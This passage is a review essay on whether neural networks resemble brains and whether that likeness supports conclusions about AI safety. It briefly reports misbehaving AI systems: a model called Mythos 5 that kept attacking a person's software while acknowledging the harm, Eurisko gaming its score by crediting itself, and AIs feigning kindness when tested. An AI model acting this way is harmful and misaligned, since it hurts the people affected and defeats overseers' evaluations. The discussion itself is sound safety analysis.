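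Some of those failures may be temporary. Wichmann (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, points out that some newer networks rely on shape about as much as people do. But *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that as image networks have become larger and more accurate, their strategies have become less like those of humans. So the link Yamins and colleagues found in small networks between accuracy and likeness to the brain may not hold for modern ones.

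More recent papers also give reasons to read less into high scores. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, networks trained only to imitate fMRI recordings predicted several visual areas about as well as the best networks trained on visual tasks, so different kinds of training can produce similar scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tested whether a network that matches one brain area also has that area's typical pattern of similarity to other areas. This pattern is very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce it.

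### Language models and the language network

In 2021, matching networks to brain recordings seemed even more successful for language than for vision. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 language models against three sets of recordings from the brain areas that respond to language. The best model overall was GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights and is an early relative of today's chatbots.

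| What people did | Recording method | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read short passages | fMRI | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Read single sentences | Electrodes on the brain | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| Listened to stories | fMRI | 0.20 | 32% |

Because the ceilings are low, a high score can correspond to a weak correlation. With a ceiling of 0.32, a score of 100% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, so the model explained only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

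Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models with higher brain scores tended to be better at predicting the next word (a correlation of 0.44), but not at other language tasks. They took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction. Even untrained models with random weights scored well above chance, which suggested that their design was already somewhat brain-like.

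Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a serious problem in step 2 of the method. The 2021 study chose its test items at random, which split sentences from the same passage between the training and test sets. Brain recordings drift slowly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with language. Suppose the signal during four consecutive sentences is 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4. If only the third sentence is in the test set, anyone can predict its value by averaging the second and fourth values, without knowing what any of the sentences mean.

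To measure the effect, the researchers built a model with no information about language. It only represented sentences from the same passage similarly if they were close together in time. With randomly chosen test sentences, this model predicted the recordings better than GPT-2 XL. It also accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment with passages and 63% in another. Holding out whole passages, which is the sound way to test, reversed the pattern across GPT-2 XL's layers, so that the middle layers went from predicting the recordings worst to predicting them best.

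Feghhi and colleagues then tried to explain the remaining scores with three simple features: a sentence's length, its position in the passage, and a list of numbers for each word that stays the same whatever the context. Together these accounted for 81% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 90% in the other. The features contain no grammar, so they could hardly distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Most of the match therefore gives no evidence about whether the brain and the model combine words in the same way.

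*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, repeated the analysis with dozens of models. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories, models that better predicted the next word no longer had reliably higher brain scores, unless the comparison included the simple models that give each word a fixed list of numbers. Word position and the rate at which words appeared accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained in the brain recordings. This removes the main evidence from these recordings that language models' design is brain-like before training.

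### How much of the language result survives

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, whose reviews appear in *Open reviews* (2025), calls the criticism of these errors "unequivocally correct" but warns against discarding the rest of the field's work. Two of the three datasets came from five people each, and one of those used 52 sentences. He points to studies with better tests and more data, including one with about 100 people, in which models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain recordings. Hadidi and colleagues agree that their result applies only to the three datasets. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had chosen its test items in the faulty way.

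The basic finding that language models predict brain activity has also held up in new data. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports it for people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations appear only with models trained on human language and remain when researchers reduce the number of activations, so the match isn't merely a side effect of having many activations to choose from.

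The nature of the match is less clear. The cross-lingual study tested two popular explanations: that the brain and the model both predict upcoming words, and that both compress information. Neither could explain why some layers match the brain better than others. The match may mostly reflect the meanings of individual words, which would fit the success of the fixed word lists.

Greta Tuckute, Schrimpf and others used GPT-2 XL to choose new sentences that should strongly excite or quiet people's language areas, then showed them to people whose brain data had not been used to build the model. The sentences chosen to excite these areas nearly doubled the response compared with ordinary sentences, and those chosen to quiet them almost eliminated it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers used the model to change brain activity in a direction they had specified beforehand.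 But strange sentences generally excited the language areas and bland ones didn't, so choosing sentences by a simpler measure of strangeness might have produced much of the same effect.

### Whether larger language models are more brain-like

If language models and brains are converging on the same solution, larger and more capable models should match brains better. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) tested this with three families of models and brain recordings from nine people. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights matched the recordings reliably less well than larger ones, but models with 3 billion matched them about as well as models with 7 or 14 billion.

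Even the early improvement may be partly an artifact, because larger models have more activations per layer, which gives the linear map more inputs for predicting the recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes conflicting results about size, including a study in which the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed after correcting for the number of activations.

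Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *From Language to Cognition* (2025), which followed models of eight sizes through their training. Brain scores rose mainly while the models were learning the rules of language, and were less closely related to the knowledge and reasoning skills that kept improving afterwards. This makes sense if the recordings come from brain areas that specialize in language, since people do much of their reasoning in other areas. A model can therefore become far more capable without changing how closely it resembles those language areas. None of these studies tested models close in size to the leading models of 2026, so nobody knows how well those would score.

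*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for brain responses to stories that GPT-2 XL failed to predict, and found two main themes: social and emotional understanding, and common sense about physical things. Training the model further on these topics improved the match, so the gaps were at least partly due to what it had not learned.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reported that models trained to match brain activity less well did worse on language tests than similar models whose match had been preserved. Training that improved the match also improved the test results. This suggests that whatever the brain and the models share is useful for language, though it might just be ordinary information about words, which any good model of language would need.

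The most negative result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, a much stricter test with four parts. A model had to do the following:

- predict brain activity better than control features, such as its own activations shifted in time
- reproduce the pattern of similarities that different brain recordings have with each other
- get worse at predicting particular brain responses when Jia removed the part of its representation that should matter for them
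- come reasonably close to how well brain recordings agree with each other.

None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the test's four parts. To check that passing was possible, Jia also ran two of the parts with brain recordings in place of the model. The recordings passed on all nine measures in one dataset but on none in another. Because brain recordings can also fail, a language model's failure is weak evidence that it is unlike a brain. Still, the results show no evidence of a deep similarity, at least in these recordings.

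The same argument about correlation also applies to models that write out their reasoning. De Varda and others found that the amount of reasoning a model writes on a problem predicts how long people take to solve it. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that this doesn't show that models and people reason the same way. They have a good point, because harder problems tend to take longer whatever method someone uses.

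### Grid cells

Another way to compare networks with brains is to train a network on a task that animals perform and see whether the same kinds of cells appear. A well-known example is grid cells, neurons near the brain's memory center that fire whenever an animal reaches any point on a regular triangular grid across the floor. They seem to help the animal keep track of where it is.

Several groups trained networks to work out position from speed and direction, and found units with similar grids. This suggested that grids are the best solution to the problem, and that evolution and backpropagation had both produced it.

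Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete at MIT then trained more than 11,000 such networks in 2022 with many different settings. Trafton reports in *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* that grids appeared only under very specific constraints that biological systems don't have, and very few networks developed them otherwise. The networks were trained to reproduce the activity of simulated cells that each respond to a single place. One important choice was the profile of those cells' activity, because grids depended on a peak surrounded by a ring of suppression. Schaeffer said that researchers had needed to "bake in" the result.

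Ben Sorscher and others who had worked on the earlier models replied that their theory had already predicted which settings would produce grids. This is a good defense of the theory, but it also supports the main criticism, that the task of tracking position doesn't produce grids by itself. The networks can still help explain how a circuit with the right constraints forms a grid, but they are poor evidence that any good navigator would develop one.

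### A feature found in networks before brains

Researchers who model grid cells already know what they hope to see, and can tune a network to produce it, even by accident. This is harder to do with a feature that nobody has yet found in a brain. High-low frequency detectors are close to being such a feature. Ludwig Schubert, Cammarata and others described them in 2021 after studying the units of an image classifier. Each detector responds when one side of its small patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. This helps find the edges of objects, since photographs often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background.

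Two years later, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported something similar in mouse V1. They trained a network to predict how individual neurons would respond to pictures, used it to design several different pictures that should all excite the same neuron, and confirmed the predictions in living mice. Many neurons divided their patch of the image into two parts, one responding to a fixed pattern and the other to a texture whose exact position didn't matter. In natural photographs that excited these neurons, the division tended to fall on the boundary of an object, where coarse and fine detail met.

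The mouse neurons don't exactly match the network's units, and a single example can't show how often features carry over. Researchers have examined many network units, and people are more likely to hear about the one with a counterpart in mice than about those without. The match is still more specific than a brain score, because it shows what both systems detect and why that would be useful. The most plausible explanation is that both have to find objects whose edges often look like this.

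### Whether images made to fool networks affect people

Adversarial examples seem to be the clearest sign that networks don't see as people do, because a change that people barely notice can make a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. If network vision and human vision had nothing in common, such changes should have no particular effect on people.

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, including Goodfellow, tested this with images altered to fool ten networks at once. People saw each image for 60 to 70 milliseconds and then had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations pushed their answers towards the attack's target label, even when the picture showed neither animal. Turning the alterations upside down before adding them to a picture reduced people's accuracy much less, so the effect didn't come simply from lowering the pictures' quality.

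Because the viewing time was very short, people might have resisted the alterations if they could have looked properly. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they wanted at two altered copies of a picture, for instance of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither did, and participants often felt that they were guessing. But more often than chance, they chose the copy that the researchers had altered to make a network classify it as a cat. This happened even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

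People and networks must therefore be sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but people respond to them much more weakly. A network may label a vase a cat with near certainty, while people shift their guesses only slightly when they have to choose and would still call the object a vase.

### The level at which the likeness holds

The evidence that neural networks resemble brains is strongest for what they represent. Image networks and the visual cortex both build up from simple patterns to objects in roughly the same order, and language models contain information about words that is also found in the brain. Researchers have found these matches in several species, languages and kinds of recording, so faulty tests are unlikely to be the only explanation.

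The evidence is much weaker for procedure, meaning how a system gets from its input to its answer. When researchers change only the texture of an object or the arrangement of its parts, many networks respond differently from people. For language, most of the match in the best-known datasets comes from features too simple to be evidence about procedure. Single units show a few striking resemblances, such as the edge detectors in mice, but no general correspondence that would let someone interpret a network's units by looking them up in a map of the brain.

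## Whether resemblance to the brain supports conclusions about safety

Neural networks and brains represent some things in similar ways, but that alone doesn't show whether a network is safe. To get from the likeness to a conclusion about safety, people usually argue like this:

1. Brains have a property P. For example, they can learn to care about others.
2. Neural networks resemble brains.
3. Therefore neural networks have P, or could easily acquire it.

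The argument can also be alarming, if P is something like a desire for power. In both cases the conclusion doesn't follow, because two things can be alike in many ways and still differ in whether they have P.

### Flapping wings and voodoo dolls

Yudkowsky attacked this kind of argument in two essays from 2008, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* and *Failure by Analogy*. At the time, people hoped that neural networks would be intelligent because they resembled the brain. He compared these people with inventors who gave their flying machines flapping wings because birds flap, but never got them off the ground. He thought a network of connected units resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He also asked why people didn't compare their networks with an earthworm's brain, since earthworms have neurons too.

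He thought designers should be able to explain why a machine will work without mentioning the thing it resembles. The Wright brothers studied birds, but they could explain why their plane flew by describing how a moving wing pushes air down, and that explanation would hold even if birds had never existed.

Yudkowsky also suggested asking how shocked anyone could reasonably be if a prediction failed. Astronomers could reasonably be shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, because they have tracked it for centuries and tested the theory behind their forecasts to many decimal places. Someone who expected house prices to rise next year only because they had risen for twenty years could not reasonably be shocked if they didn't.

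Several readers replied that this is a reason to use better analogies, since a similarity in fundamental features is stronger evidence than a superficial one. For example, suppose that 10 networks out of 100 are safe. All 100 consist of connected units, so finding such units in a network leaves its chance of being safe at 10%. But if some internal mechanism is present in 80% of the safe networks and 20% of the unsafe ones, then 8 safe networks and 18 unsafe ones have it, and a network with the mechanism has an 8 in 26 chance of being safe, or about 31%.

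One reader tried to defend even superficial analogies with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. The reader argued that if X has a hundred properties and Y shares one of them, "Y has all hundred" is a simpler hypothesis than "Y has only these particular ones". But the same reader agreed that all the other possibilities combined are still more likely.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he compares a hammer with a mask of similar texture and color. The likeness doesn't help someone work out how hard the hammer is to carry around, but it matters to someone choosing a wall decoration. So anyone who argues from neural networks' resemblance to brains has to explain why the shared features are relevant to the conclusion.

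Other readers defended analogies as a source of guesses. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games is a good example. In Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes it as partly a digital version of the brain's replay of past experiences and its learning from dopamine signals. The design was inspired by the brain, and the program's scores showed that it worked. Yudkowsky accepted this use of analogy in mathematics, where people can later prove what they guessed by analogy.

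### A test for arguments from the brain

Yudkowsky granted that some resemblances are reliable, but thought that by the time people can rely on one, they usually have some idea why it holds. This suggests testing a resemblance by identifying the mechanism that produces property P in brains and then checking whether the network has it too.

A finding about animal learning can carry over to an artificial network if both share the mechanism that produces it. In the effect called blocking, a rat learns nothing about a light if a bell already predicts its food. The mechanism is error correction. A single artificial unit trained with the perceptron rule uses essentially the same formula, so it must show blocking too, even though it is otherwise nothing like a rat.

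An argument that fails the test is not evidence that the network has P. Its failure is not evidence that the network lacks P either, because a different mechanism might produce P, as fixed wings and propellers produce flight in planes. Yudkowsky seems to have overlooked this in a 2008 passage, where he wrote that nobody should expect a neural network to think unless it was as similar to human brains as human brains are to each other. Today's networks are much less similar to human brains than that, yet they can prove theorems.

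Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that this way of reasoning misled Yudkowsky about neural networks and may now be misleading him about alignment. Turner reads him as assuming that a machine can't get human-like values without many details of human evolution. Another critic pointed out that the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke lifted it, so people can succeed without the right theory. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was attacking a bad reason for confidence in neural networks, not predicting that they would fail.

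The defenders are right about most of both essays. The likeness to brains was a poor reason for confidence in 2008, and the later success of networks doesn't make it a good one. But the passage about similarity includes a claim about what a thinking network would need, and that claim was wrong. By the same standard, a plane could fly only if it were as similar to a bird as birds are to each other.

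### Chimpanzees, retrievers and evolution

Arguments about AI risk also use many analogies unrelated to neurons. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, has complained that people choose these for the picture they create. One compares building AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but could attack its owner when it grows up. Barnett asks why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee illustrates how things could go wrong, but says it gives no reason to think that they will.

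A reader answered that Barnett's own forecast, in which AI systems fit into society because people train them for human roles, also assumes that the future will resemble something familiar. An analogy at least makes that assumption visible. The reply has some force, since nobody can examine systems that don't exist yet. But it doesn't help anyone choose between the chimpanzee and retriever analogies. To choose, someone would have to identify what makes adult chimpanzees dangerous and look for it in an AI.

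Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, offers vague theory illustrated with long parables instead of the evidence they expected. They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say that their own work on AI will destroy the world. The objection is still awkward for Yudkowsky because he made the same one to others in 2008.

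The most important analogy of this kind is between training and evolution. Natural selection favored people who had many descendants, but people invented contraception and ice cream, and pursue all sorts of things that don't help them reproduce. Soares and others infer that training an AI for one goal may produce an AI that wants something else. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who works with Turner, replies that the analogy matches up the wrong parts:

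| What it does | In people | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has picked up | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies this to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations |

Evolution changes the genome, whereas training changes an AI's weights. A person's desires develop mostly during life, and evolution influences them only indirectly. People who grow up with ice cream eat it, their reward circuits respond to the sugar and fat, and they learn to want more. Our ancestors didn't first learn to want gazelles and then switch to ice cream. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions.

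Pope is right that evolution and training work differently, so human evolution is weak evidence about how far a trained network's goals will stray. But the danger doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution. One of Eurisko's heuristics earned a high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers, without doing any useful work. Pope says that avoiding such mistakes isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

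The main safety arguments about the brain itself need different kinds of likeness:

| Argument | Likeness it needs |
|---|---|
| People learn their values, so machines can too | Learning |
| Innate circuits give people their motives, so a brain-like learner without them would lack those motives | Learning, with a difference in what drives it |
| Copying particular features of the brain would make AI safer | Wiring, representations or motives, depending on the feature |
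| Digital systems can share what they learn, so they may outstrip people | None |
| AI that is better than people should stop resembling brains | None |

Brain scores measure representations, so even a perfect score would say little about the two arguments that depend on learning.

### Learning to have values

Turner and Pope argue that researchers who want to give an AI values should study how people get theirs, since people are the only known beings with both general intelligence and human values. Their approach, shard theory, focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime, according to AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope.

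Turner and Pope's favorite example is that some people care about diamonds. The genome can't connect a reward directly to the idea of a diamond, because each brain learns that idea for itself and nothing in the genome determines which cells will represent it. The same goes for people's love of their own families. They think that the genome supplies fairly crude rewards, and that the brain then strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came before a reward. Over the years this produces many separate motives, or "shards", each of which becomes active in particular situations.

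The argument passes part of the test because it relies on a specific mechanism, learning from rewards on top of a model of the world that comes mostly from prediction. Companies train language models in roughly this way, so we can reasonably expect that a network can acquire motives nobody wrote into it. But the mechanism doesn't determine which motives it acquires, since the same kind of learning can produce a nurse or a torturer.

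Critics reply that people aren't reliably safe. Most people treat animals much worse than other people, and someone who had always been able to crush all opposition might never learn to care about anyone else. An AI far more powerful than people might be in a similar position. Turner and Pope answer that some people, such as parents and vegans, do care about those weaker than themselves, and that researchers should find out why. They see the differences between people as a hopeful sign. Choosing the kindest person out of 1,000 takes about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and they think a deliberate effort could select much more strongly.

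That calculation assumes somebody can tell who is kindest. If people can pass the test by pretending, ten rounds of selection may produce someone who is excellent at pretending to be kind. An AI that recognizes when it is being tested creates the same problem.

Soares gives a more detailed reply in *Niceness is unnatural*. He thinks that kindness helped our ancestors have children, probably by making it easier to form alliances, but that other traits could have served the same purpose. An AI might win trust by building a record of honesty or letting others inspect its reasoning, without caring about anyone. Even a mind that adopted some of its partners' goals could differ from people in how many it adopted, how long it stayed patient, and what kind of power corrupted it.

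He also suggests that empathy may arise because people understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining another person's pain produces something like pain. An AI might represent people in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself, and then imagining their pain would have no such effect. Finally, he worries that reflection could change an AI's values. An AI that was kind only to people it could see might notice the inconsistency and resolve it by becoming kind to everyone, or by giving up kindness.

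Soares's idea about empathy is useful because researchers could test it. They could look inside a language model for the features that represent its own failures and those that represent other people's suffering, then check whether changing one set affects the other. He offers the idea as an example, not as proof that AI systems will lack empathy. Language models learn from text in which people describe themselves and others in the same words, so the ways they represent themselves and others might overlap more than he expects.

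A comment on *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* argues that innate drives only ground human values, and that people learn most of the details through language. If so, language models have access to much of the same material. But a model can represent what people value well enough to answer questions about it and still not act on it. When researchers replayed the cyberattack by Mythos 5, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person, and went on attacking.

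*What should we think about shard theory* accepts that the theory describes people and current language models fairly well, but expects it to describe future systems less well. A more capable AI that reflected on its many motives might settle on a few of them and pursue those relentlessly. Shard theory doesn't rule this out, and human examples help little because no person has ever been able to rewrite their own motives at will.

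### Built-in teachers

Steven Byrnes also starts from how the brain gets its motives, but he puts more weight on what people are born with. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, begins with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved circuits that supply the reward function. These circuits make pain bad, and food good when a person is hungry. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that even the desires for compassion and justice ultimately come from the steering system.

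Marblestone supports the theory and explains it by comparing species. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. The two species learn different things because their steering systems reward different things.

The theory has to explain how a fixed circuit can respond to ideas that it doesn't contain. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but evolution can't have built a detector for admired scientists. Byrnes's answer is that the brain has many "Thought Assessors", each of which learns to predict one signal from the steering system. Their learning resembles that of Rosenblatt's unit, with the steering system providing the correct answers:

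1. An innate circuit makes a baby laugh when there is a mild sign of danger but the baby is basically safe, as in tickling.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many cells in the learning system and tries to predict the laughter. It strengthens the connections that help and weakens the rest.
3. As the child learns more abstract ideas, the assessor can connect these to laughter as well. Eventually an awkward remark at dinner can have the same effect as tickling.

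Several findings are consistent with this account. A large share of the cell types in a mouse's brain are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the detailed instructions that evolved were located there. Researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company and others that control mating. When a young songbird practices, some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to its tutor's song, so a reward can depend on something the animal has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which is some evidence for many separate teaching signals.

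This is good evidence that complicated innate rewards exist, but much weaker evidence for Thought Assessors. Marblestone says nobody has validated the theory in detail. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject its starting point, because they think evolution built specialized abilities into the cortex itself. If they are right, copying the human reward function might not be enough to produce human motives.

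Byrnes bases his conclusion about safety on the gap between the two systems. Programmers who built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with the full range of human abilities, on the brain's principles would have to write its reward function. If they chose badly, the AGI would be indifferent to whether people lived or died. He gives the example of MuZero, a program that learns to play games, which would make random moves forever and never begin to pursue justice if its reward were always 0.

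The MuZero example shows that motives need a source, but not that the source must be a copy of human instincts. Byrnes agrees, and describes two routes in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*: programmers could decide what the AGI should try to do and build it accordingly, or they could give it humanlike social instincts. He argues that raising an AGI in a loving family would not be enough. On his theory, this works with children because they are born with drives that respond to affection, whereas an AGI would have only the drives its programmers gave it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines researchers who already have a powerful brain-like AGI that behaves like a "ruthless sociopath", and asks what reward function he would tell them to write, a question he is still working on.

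This argument does better on the test than most because it identifies a source of human motives that a newly built learner wouldn't have. Its weakness is that it applies only if the AGI learns as a brain does. Byrnes considers language models a different class of system because they get most of their abilities by imitating human-written text, which he thinks makes them better at following instructions sensibly. Marblestone concedes that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, the theory has little bearing on AI safety.

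The two classes overlap somewhat, however, because companies also train language models with rewards. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Mythos 5 reasoned so badly about its victim because training had put too much weight on completing tasks. Byrnes's argument becomes more relevant as rewards account for more of a model's behavior and imitation for less.

### Copying particular features of the brain

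In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone, list human traits that they would like AI to have: coping well with unfamiliar situations, exploring safely, understanding what others mean by an instruction, and cooperating. They then consider ways to use neuroscience to give AI these traits, such as imitating the brain's representations of what it sees, training AI on brain recordings, designing it to reason more like people do, and working out the brain's reward functions.

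The best evidence concerns vision. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice as the animals looked at photographs. They then trained networks to classify images, with a penalty when the networks' responses to two pictures were more or less similar than the mouse neurons' responses. These networks classified ordinary pictures about as well as networks trained without the penalty, but they did much better with noisy pictures and were harder to fool with adversarial examples.

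A year later, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of standard image networks with a simulation of the brain's visual area V1 and trained the remaining layers as usual. The simulation had fixed filters based on measurements from monkeys, and random noise like that of real neurons. On a mixture of adversarial attacks and everyday image damage such as blur, the altered networks did 18% better than the originals and 3% better than the best earlier defenses.

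In these experiments, researchers put a particular brain-like feature into a network and measured whether the network became more robust. This avoids the usual weakness of arguments from the brain, which is assuming that a network with one brain-like part is brain-like in general. But the improvements were partial, and robust vision is only a small part of safety, since a model that never misclassified an image could still attack a stranger's software project.

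The proposal is at a much earlier stage for cooperation, which matters more. Nobody can yet copy the circuits that make people care about each other, because nobody knows in enough detail what those circuits reward. Hinton has suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct, since a baby manages to control a far more capable mother. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's theory could turn it into a research program. Until someone finds the mechanism and puts it into a network, the example of mothers only shows that such an instinct can exist in an animal.

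### Hinton's argument from difference

Hinton's best-known warning relies on a difference between networks and brains. For decades he expected AI to improve as it became more like the brain. In 2023, when he left Google, he said he had come to think digital systems might already have a better way of learning than brains, because they can share what they learn.

Two copies of a network have the same weights, so they can learn from different examples and combine the results. Suppose one weight is 1 in both copies and the learning rate is 0.1. One copy processes a medical text, and the derivative of its error with respect to this weight is −1. The other processes a legal text, and its derivative is −3. The average is −2, so both copies change the weight to 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. After this is done for every weight, each copy has learned something from a text that only the other processed. Companies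 train large models this way on thousands of chips.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths because their brains have no matching synapses. A connection strength that is useful in one brain would be useless in another, so people have to teach each other through words and examples. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to say that much. This comparison exaggerates the difference between speech and weight sharing, since a single update contains far less new information than the full set of weights, but the difference is still enormous.

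The argument doesn't depend on the test, because the mechanism is in the network and anyone can check that it works. But it explains only how an AI could come to know far more than any person, not what the AI would do with that knowledge, so it supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw. Most models also keep their weights fixed after release, so millions of copies in use don't automatically learn from each other's conversations.

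The ability to copy networks has both risks and benefits for safety. If a model has a dangerous flaw, every copy has it, whereas different people have different flaws. But developers can correct a model once and replace all its copies, and researchers can run the same copy through hundreds of variations of an incident. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed Mythos 5's decision, which nobody could have done with a human hacker's decision.

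### When resemblance becomes a limit

Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, a post on the blog of Poggio's laboratory at MIT, questions whether AI should resemble the brain at all. By "alignment" he means likeness to the brain, not the pursuit of human goals. He accepts that this likeness is a useful sign of competence in systems that are no better than people, but argues that forcing a more capable machine to process information as people do would hold it back.

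His main example is from the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. The program had calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won the game. Cheung concludes that researchers should judge AI by whether it achieves goals that people care about, such as cures and discoveries, and not by whether it thinks like a human.

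AlphaGo's move shows that good play can look strange to people. It doesn't show that AlphaGo represented the board in a way no brain could, since a player with ordinary human ideas might find the same move by looking further ahead. A machine that resembles a brain could also be better than any person, by being faster or by sharing what it learned among many copies. So resembling a brain need not limit ability. But as image networks have become more accurate, their strategies have become less like people's, which is some evidence that resemblance can decline as ability grows.

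Cheung's argument is about ability, but it also raises a problem for safety. If the most capable systems are also the least like brains, then evidence from human learning and motives will apply least to the systems that could do the most damage. Judging these systems by their results won't fully replace that evidence. People can check whether a Go program won, but a drug or piece of software that an AI designs may seem successful for years before anyone discovers the harm it does.
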